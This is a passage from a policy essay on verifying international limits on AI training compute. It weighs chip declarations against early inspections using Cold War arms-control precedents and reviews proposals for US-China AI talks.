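### Reassure first or inspect first

Critics of starting with reassurance worry that it could give false comfort. Darilek recalls the fear that a government might announce a military exercise, and even invite observers, as cover for a surprise attack. Similarly, B could publish an accurate list of its commercial chips while training a forbidden model on secret ones. If there is no limit yet, A may also have no agreed penalty to impose when it discovers the deception.

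Declarations may not even reassure. In January 1989 the Warsaw Pact published figures that it said showed military equality with NATO. Washington and NATO dismissed the figures because they included naval forces and American troops with missions outside Europe, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Sees Massaging of Numbers in Warsaw Pact Data*. An agreed format for declarations would have removed at least that objection.

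Delaying inspections is a bigger problem for AI than it was for tanks. Eleven years passed between the notices agreed at Helsinki and the inspections agreed at Stockholm. If algorithms improve threefold a year, 54,000 chips could next year train a model that takes 161,000 today. A's sensors would have to find a much smaller hidden cluster, and B would have had a year to build it.

However, declarations are cheap and quick, and A can immediately compare B's list with its own intelligence. If A kept believing that B had 4 million chips, it might try to match them. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, the 2.8 million chips that B doesn't have would cost A $84 billion. Declarations are also useful even if they reassure nobody, because inspectors need a list to check.

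Low trust doesn't have to delay inspections, either. Darilek explains that European governments wanted the Stockholm measures to be verifiable partly because relations had worsened so much since Helsinki. A and B's staged agreement draws on both arguments. Declarations start at once and inspection dates are fixed at signature, so B can't publish a list, enjoy the benefit and then spend years discussing whether to admit inspectors.

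The United States and China are nowhere near such an agreement, and Americans disagree about how ambitious the two countries' AI talks should be. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want regular exchanges between technical experts on testing models and reducing risks, with no bargaining. They would consider "red lines" only after the two countries had gradually built confidence. They contrast this with the views of Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants the talks to aim for some constraints on both countries, and the analyst Paul Triolo, who thinks the talks could define red lines as part of a crisis-management system.

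MacCarthy and Schonander's plan is the easiest to start, but it would do little to ease a fear like A's about the number of chips. If the European record is a guide, it may not make the parties much more willing to accept limits either. Its main contribution to a later agreement could be a group of officials and engineers who already know one another.

Setting up a standing body for A and B will take some work, because it would need both engineers who can discuss details such as kilowatts per chip and officials senior enough to get a data hall opened to inspectors. An earlier US–China channel on AI met in Geneva in May 2024 but did not continue after the American administration changed. MacCarthy and Schonander blame the poor discussion in Geneva on a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political officials. Asia Society thinks both sides relied too much on generalists,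 and that neither government yet has an institution with both the expertise to evaluate frontier models and the authority to act on the results.
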